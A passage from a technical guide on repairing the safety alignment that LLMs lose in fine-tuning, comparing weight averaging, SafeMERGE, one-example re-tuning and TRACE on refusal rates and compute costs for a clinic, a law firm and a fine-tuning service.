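The calibrated threshold for SafeMERGE was 0.95, well above the 0.6 to 0.8 that Djuhera and colleagues recommend. If the library applies the threshold in the same way, the repair replaced far more of the fine-tuning update than usual. Published defaults can reduce the number of settings to test, but they don't suit every model.

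Whether the repair succeeded depends on the requirements. Suppose a hospital wants a refusal rate within 5 points of the aligned model's on both tests. The repaired model passes on AdvBench, where it is 4 points below, but fails on HarmBench, where it is 15 points below. Under the guide, the next step would be Safe LoRA or NPO, but the published case goes no further than weight arithmetic.

Seth and colleagues also examined individual answers to 18 test prompts. The fine-tuned model had deflected a request to forge a prescription, and the repaired model clearly refused it, but not every answer improved. They had also identified about 450 neurons that might be involved in refusal. None of the three calibrated methods edits individual neurons, so a developer using one of them could skip that analysis.

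### A finished model and no safety data

Nobody has tested the plans below as a whole. They apply the costs and results described so far to three common situations.

Suppose a clinic has downloaded a medical fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B but has no safety examples and no access to the original training data. It should first confirm which aligned model the fine-tune came from, since averaging the fine-tune with a different version could damage it. The clinic should then test both models on public sets of harmful and harmless requests and perhaps 200 medical questions of its own. It needs the medical questions to measure how much of the domain gain a merge preserves.

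If the aligned model is safe enough and the fine-tune is not, averaging is the natural repair to try first. Testing four values of λ, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, would show whether refusals return before medical performance drops. With 400 safety prompts per value, this takes 1,600 answers, less than a third of one full test. The clinic can then try values between the two most promising ones and run the full suite on the best.

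If no value of λ meets both requirements, or if the aligned model is itself too unsafe, the clinic should try re-tuning. It can copy the published single example, so it needs no safety data of its own. Training takes about a minute on suitable hardware, and most of the added work is one more test. That test must include harmless questions about overdoses, poisons and controlled drugs, because one-example re-tuning has had little testing for over-refusal.

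### A training run about to start

A law firm that is about to fine-tune a model on its own documents can add safety data without making training much longer. I expect 500 to 2,500 safety examples to be a reasonable starting range, including harmless legal questions about crimes to limit over-refusal. If the firm has 50,000 domain examples, even 2,500 safety examples lengthen the run by 5%.

Choosing the wrong mixture of documents and safety examples wastes the most time. If one run takes six hours, comparing three mixtures takes 18 hours of training and about one hour of safety testing. A pilot on a tenth of the documents would be faster, but its results could be misleading. Keeping all the safety examples would make their share of the data ten times as large, while cutting them in proportion would leave too few to predict the results of the full run.

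The firm should therefore train with LoRA if it can, and keep the adapter separate from the aligned model. If the finished model refuses too often or has still lost some safety, the firm can lower λ and test again without retraining. Lowering λ weakens everything the adapter learned, including the legal skill and the new refusals, so it suits only small corrections. If the model complies too often and the firm cannot accept any loss of legal skill, a short re-tuning run is the better second step.

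### A service with many customers

A company that fine-tunes models for customers cannot predict how much safety each model will lose. But it can use any of the repairs, because it has the aligned model and the customers' data, and it controls every training run.

A reusable update saves the most computing time when a developer has many customers. TRACE takes 1,245 seconds once, plus 0.41 seconds for each fine-tune, while one-example re-tuning takes 72 seconds per model. Re-tuning would therefore take longer in total from about 18 customers. For 1,000 customers, it would take 20 hours, compared with 28 minutes for TRACE. These times come from different models and hardware, so the break-even point is only approximate.

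Yet running a full 20-minute safety test on each of those 1,000 models would take 333 hours, many times longer than either repair. Even a short 400-prompt test on each model would take 25 hours in total. The company should choose mainly by how reliably a repair works across customers, because a method that often fails will need more testing and second attempts.

The company could first run the short test on each model, because some repairs worsen models that have lost little safety. If a model fails, the company could apply the reusable update and test it again. If it still fails, the company could repeat the fine-tuning with safety examples mixed in, since it has the customer's data. It should also hold back a small part of each upload from training, perhaps 5%, because otherwise it has no way to check that the repair has preserved what the customer paid for.
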